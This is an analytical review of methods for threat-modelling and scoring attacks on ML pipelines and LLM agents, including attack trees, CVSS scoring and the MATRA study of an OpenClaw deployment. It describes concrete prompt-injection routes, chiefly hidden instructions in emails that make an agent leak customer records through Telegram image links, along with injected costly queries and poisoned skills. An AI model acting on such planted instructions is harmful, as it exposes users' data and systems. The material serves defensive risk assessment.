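Bitton and colleagues listed 15 components of a production pipeline, using Uber's and Google's platforms as references. They also listed 21 attack techniques and, to score them, asked eight experts in security and machine learning to compare attributes two at a time. In one comparison, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data resembling the training set or control over what a sensor records, and rated the difference on a nine-level scale.

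Comparing the team's 11 categories of access with one another would take 55 such questions, so the team used the analytic hierarchy process, which sorts the categories into small groups and has experts compare only those in the same group. The process also checks each expert's answers for contradictions, such as rating A harder than B, B harder than C, and C harder than A. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them.

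The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. They rated tampering and the disclosure of information as more severe than denial of service. The access and knowledge that an attack requires had more influence on its score than the harm it does, which put three techniques at the top:

- **Evasion by trial and error.** The attacker keeps altering an input and watches the model's decisions until it makes the desired mistake.
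- **Evasion with a substitute.** The attacker trains another model on similar data, finds an input that fools it, and tries the same input on the target.
- **Model extraction.** The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.

All three can work from outside the system. Poisoning scored fairly low despite the harm it can do, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

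The eight experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the researchers count anything above 0.6 as strong. Their opinions were therefore similar, but they could still be wrong. A general score also has to assume a typical attacker, so the low score for poisoning would be misleading if the attacker were an employee who maintains the training data.

### How a model becomes a node in an attack graph

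An attack graph can show what access an attacker could gain, whereas a general score has to assume it. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, the program that applies rules to facts about a network, with facts and rules for machine learning. One fact records that a model exists and identifies its pipeline, learning algorithm, model file and training data, and the computers that hold the file and the data. The program can then connect control of a file on one computer with influence over decisions made on another.

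The rule for evasion by trial and error has five conditions:

| Condition | How the program knows |
|---|---|
| Someone malicious is present | The analyst enters it |
| The model exists | The analyst enters it |
| The model is vulnerable to evasion | The analyst enters it |
| The attacker can query the model and see its decisions | A second rule derives it from the network |
| The attacker knows what task the model performs | The analyst enters it, or another rule derives it |

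The second rule applies when a prediction service gives access to the model. If the attacker can reach the service's computer through the right port and the access controls allow the connection, the program infers that the attacker can query the model. This satisfies the fourth condition of the evasion rule. If the other four conditions also hold, the program adds the fact that the attacker can make the model give wrong answers.

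In the drawing, every fact and every rule is a node, including the fact that the model exists. Rules work like AND nodes, and conclusions work like OR nodes. The fact about the model therefore feeds into the evasion rule alongside the facts about ports and access controls, and the rule leads to the attacker's goal.

Another rule describes how an attacker can reach the same goal by poisoning, and it has ten conditions. For example, the attacker must be able to write to the training data, and the owner must retrain the model continuously, or the poisoned examples would have no effect. The attacker can get write access through an ordinary break-in, so a flaw in a website can become the first step in an attack on the model.

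### A worked example with two paths

Bitton and colleagues tested the extension on a small, deliberately vulnerable network. A web server and a prediction service accept connections from the internet. The feature store, a database of inputs prepared for the model, is behind a second firewall. A training server uses this data to produce a new model every hour. The attacker poses as an ordinary client of the prediction service and wants the model to give a wrong answer. To keep the graph readable, the researchers allowed only one kind of evasion and one kind of poisoning.

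The program found two main paths. On path 1, the attacker connects to the prediction service and alters inputs until the model makes the desired mistake. On path 2, the attacker exploits a flaw in the web server, uses that server to reach the feature store, and exploits a second flaw to alter the training data, which poisons the next model.

The risk of a path is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. For an ordinary flaw, the likelihood is 0.71 if CVSS rates the attack's complexity as low, 0.61 if medium and 0.35 if high. For an attack on the model, the likelihood depends on how well that kind of attack performs. Every other condition gets a likelihood of 1.

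| | Path 1: evasion | Path 2: poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.6 | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 (tampering) | 0.66 (tampering and denial of service) |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The researchers conclude that the owner should deal with path 1 first. Poisoning does more harm in their example, but it depends on two break-ins that may fail.

This ranking depends on likelihood values that the paper gives inconsistently. In the example, an attack that performs poorly gets a likelihood of 0.35, but the paper's equation assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform poorly. The example makes more sense, because an attack that performs well should be more likely to succeed. The equation's values would reverse the order, giving path 2 a risk of 0.203 and path 1 a risk of 0.201. The impact is also uncertain. The paper's catalogue lists this kind of poisoning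 as tampering only, which would lower the impact to 0.33 and halve the risk of path 2 to 0.05.

The paths do not depend on these numbers. A list of attacks on models would have included poisoning but not the flaw in the web server. An ordinary network scan could have found the flaw but would not have connected it to the model. The graph also shows that repairing the web server would block path 2 as drawn. Path 1 is harder to close because the clients need to query the model too.

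### A ranking without a tree

People who know their AI system well may know little about attacks on machine learning. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) gives such owners a questionnaire instead of a tree or graph. Shabtai had also worked on the MulVAL extension. The researchers considered existing tools inadequate because most tested a model's technical robustness without accounting for its deployment, its dependencies, or whether a particular attacker could carry out the attack.

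The owner first chooses one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers every question with that person in mind. Some questions concern access, such as how easily this person could alter the model's inputs. Others ask how severe each kind of harm would be. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system, and a program then scores a fixed list of attacks:

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact.

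Feasibility starts as the product of the owner's answers, each between 0 and 1, about everything the attack requires. Impact combines the severities of the harms. For example, severities of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. (The printed formula omits the "1 −", without which worse harms would lower the score.) An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.7 and an impact of 0.8 would score about 4.5 out of 10. If an attack can also work physically, for example with a sticker on a road sign, the program estimates the likelihood of the physical attack separately and combines the two likelihoods.

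Some attacks get a score of zero because they are impossible. For instance, an attack that needs the model's confidence scores cannot work if the model outputs only its decisions. This is a form of pruning, applied to a list of attacks instead of the branches of a tree.

A language model extracted the success rates from academic papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. The program looks for attacks on similar systems and uses looser matches if it finds none. Since 56% of the papers concern computer vision, estimates for other systems are more likely to depend on looser matches.

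The program takes the logarithms of the feasibility products and rescales them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. An attack's score therefore depends partly on the other attacks in the list. If the owner introduced controls that halved the product for every attack, the most feasible attack would still get 1, so its final risk score would not change.

For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest ranking the attacks on each model separately, then merging the lists in order of score. The merged ranking can be misleading, because a feasibility of 1 may describe a very easy attack on one model and a difficult attack on a better-protected one.

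### What six system owners thought of the ranking

Shapira and colleagues applied the method to six real systems, including a malware filter for email and a controller for satellite beams. Their main example is a model for an online shop that scores product reviews and shows the best ones first. The threat actor is someone who poses as a buyer and submits reviews. The five highest-ranked attacks are below, with their scores before and after adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them:

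| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revise reviews repeatedly and watch where they appear | 5.98 | 1.80 |
| Develop misleading reviews on a substitute model | 5.59 | 1.68 |
| Slow the system down, guided by its response times | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Slow the system down, using a substitute model | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Copy the model | 2.68 | 2.68 |

As with email approval at the law firm, a defence against the leading attacks moves others to the top. The new scores for the first two attacks are probably too low, because the program multiplies each old score, which already includes the success rate before retraining, by the success rate after retraining. If retraining cut the success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but this calculation would reduce it by 70%.

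To check the rankings, Shapira and colleagues showed each system's leading attacks to the developers and researchers who had filled in its questionnaire. These respondents agreed that the attacks were the most significant risks. Three experts on attacks against machine learning also discussed each system and rated the rankings' accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

The developers' agreement is weak evidence, because their answers helped produce the rankings. If the owners of the shop say that misleading reviews would do the most harm, the program will tend to put attacks with misleading reviews at the top, and the owners will find that sensible. The experts did not fill in the questionnaires, but they saw the program's output before judging it and gave their ratings as a group. A more informative test would have had each expert rank the attacks alone, without seeing the output, and then compared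 the results.

The experts found one omission and recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a monitoring system may notice someone who sends many. This could affect the shop's highest-ranked attack, in which the attacker submits one version of a review after another.

### Generic trees and graphs of real networks

The attack trees from Xiong and colleagues are generic, so an online shop and a hospital could both start from the same branch on poisoning. The shop's owner would still have to find out whether a reviewer can write to the training data, and the hospital's owner whether a patient can.

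*STRIDE AI*, a set of slides, includes a small attack tree for a specific system. The attacker's goal is to tamper with a stream of training data, and the steps below it include stealing credentials for either of two components, LIGHT and TOREADOR, or using an unauthenticated connection between them. An engineer can check whether that connection requires a login. The tree is of little use for systems without those components, except as a template.

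MulVAL can derive access for a whole network, but only once there is a network to scan. The questionnaire from Shapira and colleagues instead asks the owner to judge the access, so it works on a design as well as on a finished system. However, its ranking depends on what the owner knows. In the network from the previous example, an owner unaware of the web server's flaw might answer that outsiders have almost no way to alter the training data. Poisoning would then get a low score, although the graph contains a complete path to it.

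In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) focus on describing the system, the step before building an attack tree. They argue that trees are good at showing how an attack unfolds but provide no means of modelling a system or finding its threats systematically. Their case study is a healthcare system in which sensors send a patient's readings through a phone to a hospital, where a model makes predictions. They drew the system as a data flow diagram with 25 flows, then applied STRIDE to its parts.

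The threats an analyst finds depend on how they draw the model. Some earlier studies drew it as an external entity, the symbol for outsiders such as users. Under STRIDE, an analyst checks that symbol only for spoofing and repudiation, and so would never ask whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew the place where the hospital keeps its models as a data store, which analysts using STRIDE do check for tampering and disclosure.

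They also criticise an assessment of an intrusion detection system that used attack trees for attacks on the model and STRIDE for everything else. Analysing the two separately makes it easy to miss attacks that combine them. To copy a model, for example, an attacker may first have to get around the hospital's limit on queries, which is an ordinary break-in. Jaal and Bahsi cover both kinds of threat in one analysis, but they do not score the threats or choose defences.

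### What a case report can establish

A case report can show that people are able to carry out a method. Jaal and Bahsi produced a list of threats for a system with many parts, and MulVAL generated a graph from the new rules. The six questionnaires show that developers could answer the questions for real systems and get a ranking they considered useful.

Nobody compared the rankings in these assessments with attacks on the same systems, so the rankings cannot be shown to be correct. Hired testers could attack each system without seeing its ranking, using the access and budget of the chosen attacker. Their success or failure would test the estimates of feasibility, but not the assumptions about attackers' motives.

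Records of past attacks could provide a rougher check. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) studied 89 real-world attack scenarios from MITRE's ATLAS database. A researcher could see whether highly ranked attacks also appear often in such a collection. But such a collection includes only attacks that somebody discovered and reported. Its systems also differ from the one under assessment, whose owner may already have blocked the highest-ranked attack because of the ranking.

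## Published assessments of LLM applications and agents

An attacker can do more with a language model than with a classifier, because a language model follows instructions and may have tools to carry them out. Three assessments from 2026 apply attack trees to such systems. Two are by the same researchers and cover the same medical assistant, so any difference in their scores comes mostly from the scoring method. The third covers an AI agent with access to a small company's customer database.

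### A medical assistant rated from 1 to 5

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, Nagaraja and Bahsi assess the design of an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. Software called an orchestrator coordinates the assistant's other parts. It plans each task, fetches patient records, calls outside services such as translators, and sends prompts to the language model.

The researchers consider three attacker goals: interfering in medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to them. They publish scores only for the first. Its tree has five main branches:

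- prompt injection
- session mismanagement, where the attacker takes over a conversation or corrupts what the system remembers of it
- interception, where the attacker alters messages between the user and the website
- orchestration errors, where the attacker adds, skips or misdirects tasks
- model tampering, where the attacker poisons or replaces the model

Each attack's likelihood rating depends on how much the attacker must know about clinical work and how technically difficult the attack is. A rating of 2 means unlikely, 3 possible and 4 likely.

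| Branch | Clinical knowledge needed | Technical complexity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Low | Low | 4 |
| Session mismanagement | Medium | Medium | 3–4 |
| Interception | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Orchestration errors | High | Medium to high | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | Medium | High | 2–3 |

It makes sense to ask about clinical knowledge. An attacker who wants the assistant to skip an allergy check has to know that the check exists and when it happens in the patient's care. Prompt injection doesn't require this knowledge, since an attacker can tell the assistant to recommend immediate discharge.

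Nagaraja and Bahsi then identify four ways an attacker could interfere with a patient's care. They rate the impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiply that rating by the likelihood. Multiplying ratings has the problems described earlier.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
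| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The researchers base each risk's likelihood score on the easiest branch of the tree. All five branches can lead to a misdiagnosis, and prompt injection is the easiest, so that risk scores 4 for likelihood. An unauthorised procedure is harder to cause because a misleading instruction usually also has to get past the orchestrator's approval steps. They score it 3 to balance the ease of prompt injection against the difficulty of getting past those steps.

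That 3 depends on who the attacker is. They rate orchestration errors 2 for an outsider who doesn't know how the hospital organises care, and 3 for an insider who can edit the orchestrator's settings. If the attack needs both the injection and the orchestration error, the harder step limits it, so an outsider should get a 2. The fourth risk has the opposite problem, because its 3 is the outsider's score. They rate its main cause, session mismanagement, 3 for an outsider and 4 for an insider who knows how the system's memory works.

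The scores of 12 and 9 therefore compare an insider with an outsider. Using one kind of attacker throughout changes the order:

| Risk | Published score | Outsider only | Insider only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised procedures | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The likelihood scale adds to the confusion. Its lowest level, 1, covers attacks that need insider access, whereas in the ratings above an insider has a better chance of success. Both ideas are reasonable. Few people are insiders, so an attack that only they can attempt may be rare, but it is more likely to work when one of them tries it. The hospital needs to separate the likelihood of an attempt from the likelihood of success, and NIST's threat sources would help it do so.

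How much a defence helps also depends on whether the attacker is an insider. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that if the hospital hardened the assistant against prompt injection, another branch would become the easiest. For an outsider, the next-highest rating is 3, which would reduce the misdiagnosis score from 20 to 15. An insider could switch to session mismanagement, still rated 4, so the score would stay at 20.

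They also label each branch's contribution to a risk as direct, indirect or situational. Model tampering, for example, can cause a misdiagnosis directly but leads to an unauthorised procedure only through another component. A situational path works only in unusual conditions, such as when two particular agents are active at once. These labels influence the likelihood ratings, but the researchers give no rule for converting labels into ratings, so another analyst could not reproduce that part of the judgement.

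### The same assistant scored with CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to use a more detailed scoring system, such as CVSS, in later work. They do so in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, which scores all three goals and adds defences to the trees.

For each leaf, they look for a similar weakness in the public catalogue of known software flaws, where each flaw has a CVE number and often a CVSS score. They then borrow the flaw's exploitability. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit, and if none fits, they adapt the values of a flaw with a similar point of attack. Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates exploitability from four metrics:

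| Metric | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

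The formula is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

An attack that works over the internet, has low complexity and needs no privileges or help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value.

An OR node takes the maximum of its children's scores and an AND node takes the minimum. This matches the earlier rule for skill ratings, because a high score here means an easy step. The score includes impact only at the root, because an intermediate step, such as taking over a user's session, can lead to several harms, and including impact at every step would count the same harm more than once.

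This arrangement also lets the analyst reuse a branch. Hijacking a session is equally easy whether the attacker wants to change a diagnosis or read a record, so the analyst can give it the same exploitability under both roots and change the impact.

### The prompt-injection branch

In this branch, the attacker first gains control over what reaches the model, then delivers the malicious instruction. The first stage is an OR node with five alternatives. The last column gives each alternative's score after the hospital applies the controls that Nagaraja and Bahsi choose for it.

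| Way to control the prompt | Complexity | Score | Control | Score with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | Low | 2.84 | A second login factor and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijack a user's computer | Low | 3.89 | Sessions tied to a known device | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious user | Low | 2.84 | Narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Steal a key to the programming interface | Low | 2.07 | Keys with limited powers | 0.90 |
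| Intercept the web session | High | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |

Without controls, the easiest alternative scores 3.89. Delivering the instruction also scores 3.89, whether the attacker types it directly or hides it in outside material. The path's score is the lower of the two stage scores, so it is also 3.89.

Interfering in medical procedures mainly damages integrity, and CVSS assigns a high integrity impact a value of 0.56. The impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

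A score borrowed from another product may not apply to the assistant, because CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to exploit where it exists, and nobody yet knows whether the assistant will have that flaw. The "malicious user" leaf also gets its score from a software vulnerability, even though it involves an authorised person typing something harmful and not a flaw. Nagaraja and Bahsi present the scores as approximations for an early design, when the hospital has nothing to scan.

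The paper then compares four sets of defences. Cost scores range from 1 (a minor change of settings) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Defences | Controlling the prompt | Delivering the instruction | Path | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
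| Filter and separate the prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five, with human approval of serious actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only the users' computers helps little, because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Filtering the prompts helps more and needs no changes to the rest of the system. The hospital could start with filtering if it cannot yet rebuild its logins.

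Human approval makes no difference to the final score once all five ways in are protected. Nagaraja and Bahsi find this useful because it can help the hospital avoid paying twice for the same reduction, although they still see a place for approval as a last safeguard. But the result follows from taking the minimum, which reflects only the hardest obstacle. If the hospital used chances of success instead, a reviewer who stopped four in five malicious actions would cut the path's chance by four-fifths, however hard the earlier steps were.

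The cost column is also difficult to use. Protecting all five ways in includes the device controls from the row above, yet its cost level is 2–3, while the device controls alone are rated 3. The range shows the cost levels of the cheapest and most expensive controls in the set, not their combined cost. A hospital with a fixed budget would have to estimate the total itself.

For orchestration errors, the researchers find that controls on the attack step alone, such as a list of permitted tasks, lower the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Protecting only the preconditions also gives 5.3, as does doing both.

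### Why most branches score 7.5

Across the three goals, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. Earlier tests had found that CVSS scores for individual attacks against language models varied too little. Nagaraja and Bahsi expected that scoring whole paths would help, but it mostly doesn't before defences are added.

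They acknowledge "a striking concentration" of scores and give several reasons for it. Similar scores were likely because they chose attacks that work over a network with little difficulty and gave each goal one high impact. They also assumed no defences were in place. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for some problems specific to language models, such as agents and tools calling each other in an endless loop. The stand-ins they used for these problems make different attacks look alike. They suggest version 4.0 might separate the attacks better.

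The OR rule also pushes scores up. A stage reaches the maximum of 3.89 if any one of its alternatives does, so the more alternatives a careful analyst lists, the more likely the tree's branches are to score the maximum.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the tree still shows where to act. Prompt injection and orchestration errors both score 7.5, but prompt injection depends on users' devices and weak handling of prompts, while orchestration errors depend on poor checks inside the orchestrator. This difference is real and an engineer could use it, but it comes from the structure of the tree and would be just as clear without the scores. The scores are more useful for comparing defences within a branch, where they range from 5.3 to 7.5, than for deciding which branch to defend first.

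The two assessments also disagree about which branches are easiest:

| Branch | Likelihood, from 1 to 5 | CVSS exploitability, up to 3.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Session mismanagement | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Interception | 3 | 2.22 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 |

The researchers assessed the same five branches of the same system twice, but the rankings differ. Interception falls from the middle to the bottom, while orchestration errors and model tampering rise from the bottom to a tie for first place. One reason is that CVSS has no metric for clinical knowledge, the need for which made orchestration errors difficult in the first assessment. Another is that the borrowed flaws require no privileges, whereas in the first assessment the researchers expected an attacker to need inside access or a break-in to tamper with the model.

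### A majority rule that can hide an easy route

How an attacker gets in can affect how hard the next step is. A reliable foothold makes it easier, and one that depends on rare timing makes it harder. To represent this, Nagaraja and Bahsi change the attack step's complexity to low if most of its preconditions have low complexity, and to high otherwise, including when there is a tie.

Their own example shows the problem with this. An attack step has two alternative preconditions, both of low complexity, and scores 2.84. The defender then hardens one of the two. The labels are now tied at one high and one low, so the step's complexity becomes high and its score falls to 1.62. But the attacker needs only one precondition and can still use the easy one. If that precondition scores at least 2.84, the path should still score 2.84.

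They call the tie rule conservative. In security, a conservative estimate is one that errs towards overstating the risk, and this rule lowers it.

A majority vote has the same effect even when no defence is added. The prompt-injection branch has four low-complexity preconditions and one high-complexity precondition. If an analyst adds three high-complexity ways to control the prompt, the branch has four of each, the attack step's score drops from 3.89 to 2.22, and the final score drops from 7.5 to 5.9. The score should not fall, because the attacker has gained three options and lost none.

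The analyst can fix this by scoring each way in together with the attack step, using that way's own complexity, and taking the highest result. In the example with two preconditions, the untouched precondition would keep the path's score at 2.84.

None of the path scores or final scores in the table of defences depends on the majority rule. Protecting all five entry points changes the majority from low to high, so delivering the instruction scores 2.22 instead of 3.89, but the first stage already limits the path score to 1.62. The rule could matter a lot in another tree, particularly one with two or three preconditions, where a single control can change the majority.

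### MATRA's assessment of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Van hamme and colleagues assess it in a realistic hypothetical deployment. A solo developer who runs an online booking platform instructs the agent through the messaging service Telegram and lets it answer customers' support emails. The agent can query the live database of bookings, invoices and customer details. It runs with its default settings, without a sandbox (an isolated environment that would limit what its commands can reach).

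In MATRA, the owner first considers how bad it would be if a given threat source broke each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates the impact low, moderate or high. A low impact is easy to recover from, while a high one may be permanent. The researchers identify seven assets: credentials, messaging accounts, files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the database and the platform's users. They derive nine harms from these assets, and each harm becomes the root of a tree.

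Three of the nine concern the database: leaked customer records, overload from heavy queries, and corrupted records. The other six are stolen credentials, unauthorised messages, leaked source code, false memories, weakened security settings, and fraudulent messages to the platform's users. The researchers rate the impact of false memories as moderate and that of the other eight as high.

They keep four threat sources. A malicious customer has low capability but can email the agent, so they consider this the most realistic attacker. A competitor has moderate capability and can use email or a poisoned web page. An opportunistic outsider has low to moderate capability and relies on web pages that the agent happens to visit. The fourth source is accident, which they include because the agent acts without asking anyone to confirm.

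Each tree has the harm at the root and, below it, two objectives that must both succeed. The next level lists techniques for achieving each objective, and the lowest level gives the exact routes in this system. For a customer who wants other customers' records, the main part of the tree looks like this:

- Customers' records leave the system (AND)
  - Manipulate the agent
    - Hide instructions in a support email
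  - Get the records out (OR)
    - The agent sends them with a web request from the command line
    - The agent sends them by email
    - The agent posts an image on Telegram whose web address contains them
    - The agent posts a link on Telegram whose web address contains them

The customer might hide the instructions in an attachment, as invisible characters or as a comment that a human reader would not see. The agent reads the attachment, queries the database and sends the records out in a single turn. The link works only if someone clicks on it, but the image route needs no further action because the Telegram app automatically fetches the image, which sends its address, containing the records, to the attacker's server.

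### What the controls changed

MATRA combines likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9. Van hamme and colleagues give scores for the three database harms:

| Harm | Threat source | Default score | Controls | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records leave | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, approved email recipients, cleaned-up messages | 3 |
| Heavy queries overload the database | Competitor | 9 | Limits on queries | 3 |
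| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6 | Read-only access | 3 |

In the first row, a sandbox without network access blocks the web request from the command line, but this control alone leaves the score at 9. The tool that sends email and Telegram messages runs outside the sandbox, so those routes stay open. To lower the score to 3, the developer also has to restrict the agent to approved email recipients and remove suspicious web addresses from its messages. The manipulation objective remains High throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

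Because the score depends only on the easiest route, it would stay at 9 until a developer had added all three of these controls. MATRA therefore includes a second view, the full attack surface, which considers all the feasible routes together. In this view, the sandbox helps because it removes one of those routes.

The researchers note that the agent's browser also runs outside the sandbox, so it may be another way for customers' records to leak. If the agent opened a web address containing the records, whoever ran the site would receive them. Neither the list of email recipients nor the cleaning of messages, as the researchers describe them, would stop this. The score of 3 holds only if the developer also blocks this route.

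In the second scenario, the competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instruction makes the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that is 10 billion pairs, enough to halt the platform. A time limit on queries, a check of each query's expected cost and a cap on connections reduce the score to 3. A sandbox would not help, because the agent has to reach the database to do its work.

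That final score seems inconsistent with MATRA's own tables, in which an attack vector with a High capability fit stays at Moderate likelihood however good the defences are. A competitor of moderate capability has a High fit for any step that does not require high skill, and writing a wasteful query probably doesn't require it. The tables would then give a risk of 6 instead of 3.

The accident scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent's command omits the word "unpaid" and cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed purchases. The researchers rate such an error as moderately likely, so they rate the whole scenario as only moderately likely, even though nothing would stop the command from running.

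Read-only access prevents this, but the agent then can't cancel the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. The researchers also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes final, which would still let the agent cancel those bookings. Either control could fail if the agent used the database's credentials, which the deployment keeps in a file in the agent's workspace.

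The default score of 6 combines the likelihood of an accident with the impact of an attack. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of corrupting the records as high when it is deliberate and moderate when it is accidental, but MATRA uses the highest impact rating for each harm, whoever causes it. With the moderate rating, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with read-only access.

The researchers conclude from the three cases that limiting what an agent can do is more effective than relying on detecting malicious instructions. The trees support this for the chosen deployment, although the conclusion partly follows from their assumptions. The researchers assume, citing other studies, that defences against prompt injection can reduce its chance of success but cannot eliminate it, and they rate the manipulation objective High in both attack scenarios.

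The MATRA paper also states several limits. A tree can include only what the analyst knows or the catalogues list, although its structure makes it easy to see where a new technique belongs. The likelihoods are expert judgements, and results from attack tests or operating records could improve them. The paper applies MATRA to only one agent, and a system in which agents send each other messages may need new kinds of branch. MATRA also does not cover threats specific to privacy.

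### Attackers, spread and outside checks

The three assessments differ most in how they describe the attacker:

| | Medical assistant, rated 1 to 5 | Medical assistant, CVSS | OpenClaw, MATRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unnamed, sometimes an insider | Unnamed, with the access that each borrowed flaw requires | Customer, competitor or outsider, plus accidents |
| Scores before defences | 9, 12, 16 and 20 | 13 of 15 branches at 7.5 | 6, 9 and 9 |
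| Outside check of the ratings | Planned | None reported | None reported |

Of the three, only MATRA lets the owner see which attacker a score applies to. But with the agent's default settings, the customer and the more capable competitor both get a 9. Those settings make most attacks easy, and MATRA's tables don't raise the score for extra skill on easy attacks.

The first medical assessment distinguishes best between its risks, but partly because it switches between insiders and outsiders. The other two distinguish better between defences than between attacks, which still helps an owner who has already decided to protect the system and wants to know which controls to buy.

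None of the three papers reports that anyone outside the team repeated the ratings. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to ask healthcare professionals and security practitioners to validate their first assessment, but their second describes no such exercise. In MATRA, the system's owner is supposed to rate the impacts, but this owner is imaginary. Reviewers read some of this work before publication, but that is different from scoring the same system independently. A second team could draw and rate its own tree from the same description, and the differences between the two sets of ratings would show how much the ratings depend on the analyst.

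Other organisations have examined OpenClaw separately, which allows a rough comparison. MITRE (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, built an attack graph from four cases that security researchers had reported in January and February. It ranks techniques by how often they appear in those cases and uses their maturity, meaning whether anyone has demonstrated them or used them in real attacks, as a proxy for likelihood. The ratings therefore have some basis in evidence, although four cases is a small sample.

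Users can extend OpenClaw by downloading add-ons called skills, and a researcher showed that a poisoned skill could run any code on the user's computer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates this threat Critical in its list of OpenClaw's weaknesses. MATRA's four threat sources don't include publishers of add-ons, although the imagined developer relies on a community plugin for email. NIST's list of threat sources includes suppliers, so the developer could add a publisher without changing the method.

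Another of MITRE's cases suggests arranging the trees differently. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, which let an attacker keep sending it new commands. In MATRA, false memories are a separate harm with only a moderate impact. An analyst could also place them lower in the trees, as a step towards stolen records or fraudulent messages, to show how they contribute to the more serious harms.

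### Assessments that run the agent

More recent work relies less on judgement and more on attacking the system. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) covers agents that answer questions by querying a database, as the booking platform's agent does. The researchers grouped 14 attack techniques by three attacker goals and tried them on four open-source agents and two commercial services. No system blocked the full range of attacks. The commercial services resisted many attempts to hijack them but were still vulnerable to misleading evidence and to attacks that use up resources.

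The researchers recommend treating such resource drain as a primary risk, which supports MATRA's use of a separate tree for heavy queries. They also found that replacing the underlying language model shifted the weaknesses rather than removing them, so retests after a model change have to include the attacks that the old model resisted.

Systems with several agents are harder to assess. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on their security, groups the evidence by recurring attack path, such as how a malicious agent gains admission or how a harmful instruction spreads from one agent to another. Many studies cover the spread of harmful instructions, but few directly cover one agent steering another through shared state. An analyst who extended MATRA to several agents would have little evidence for rating that kind of steering.

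The review also warns against inferring a risk from the name of an attack. The same harm can result from several paths, and one attack can cause several harms, so a tester should state what needs protection and confirm that the harm occurred. For the medical assistant, a tester who succeeded with a prompt injection would still have to show that the injected text changed a diagnosis or a prescription.

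*AgentLens* (2026) applies a similar principle before an agent goes into use. The auditor uses the agent's source code, settings, prompts and permissions to look for possible weaknesses. The auditor then runs the agent in a test environment with its normal defences on, and sends it inputs through the channels a real user or outsider would have. A suspected weakness counts only if it leads to harmful behaviour in this test. For the booking platform, such a test could show whether customers' records can actually leave through the browser.

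## Experiments on whether trees help and whether scores can be trusted

Running an agent can show that an attack works, but not whether an attack tree would have led anyone to look for it. Researchers have tested this by giving people security problems and comparing how well they do with different methods. These studies cover ordinary software, buildings and medical devices. Most of the research that covers attacks on AI systems is about scoring.

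### Attack trees against other methods

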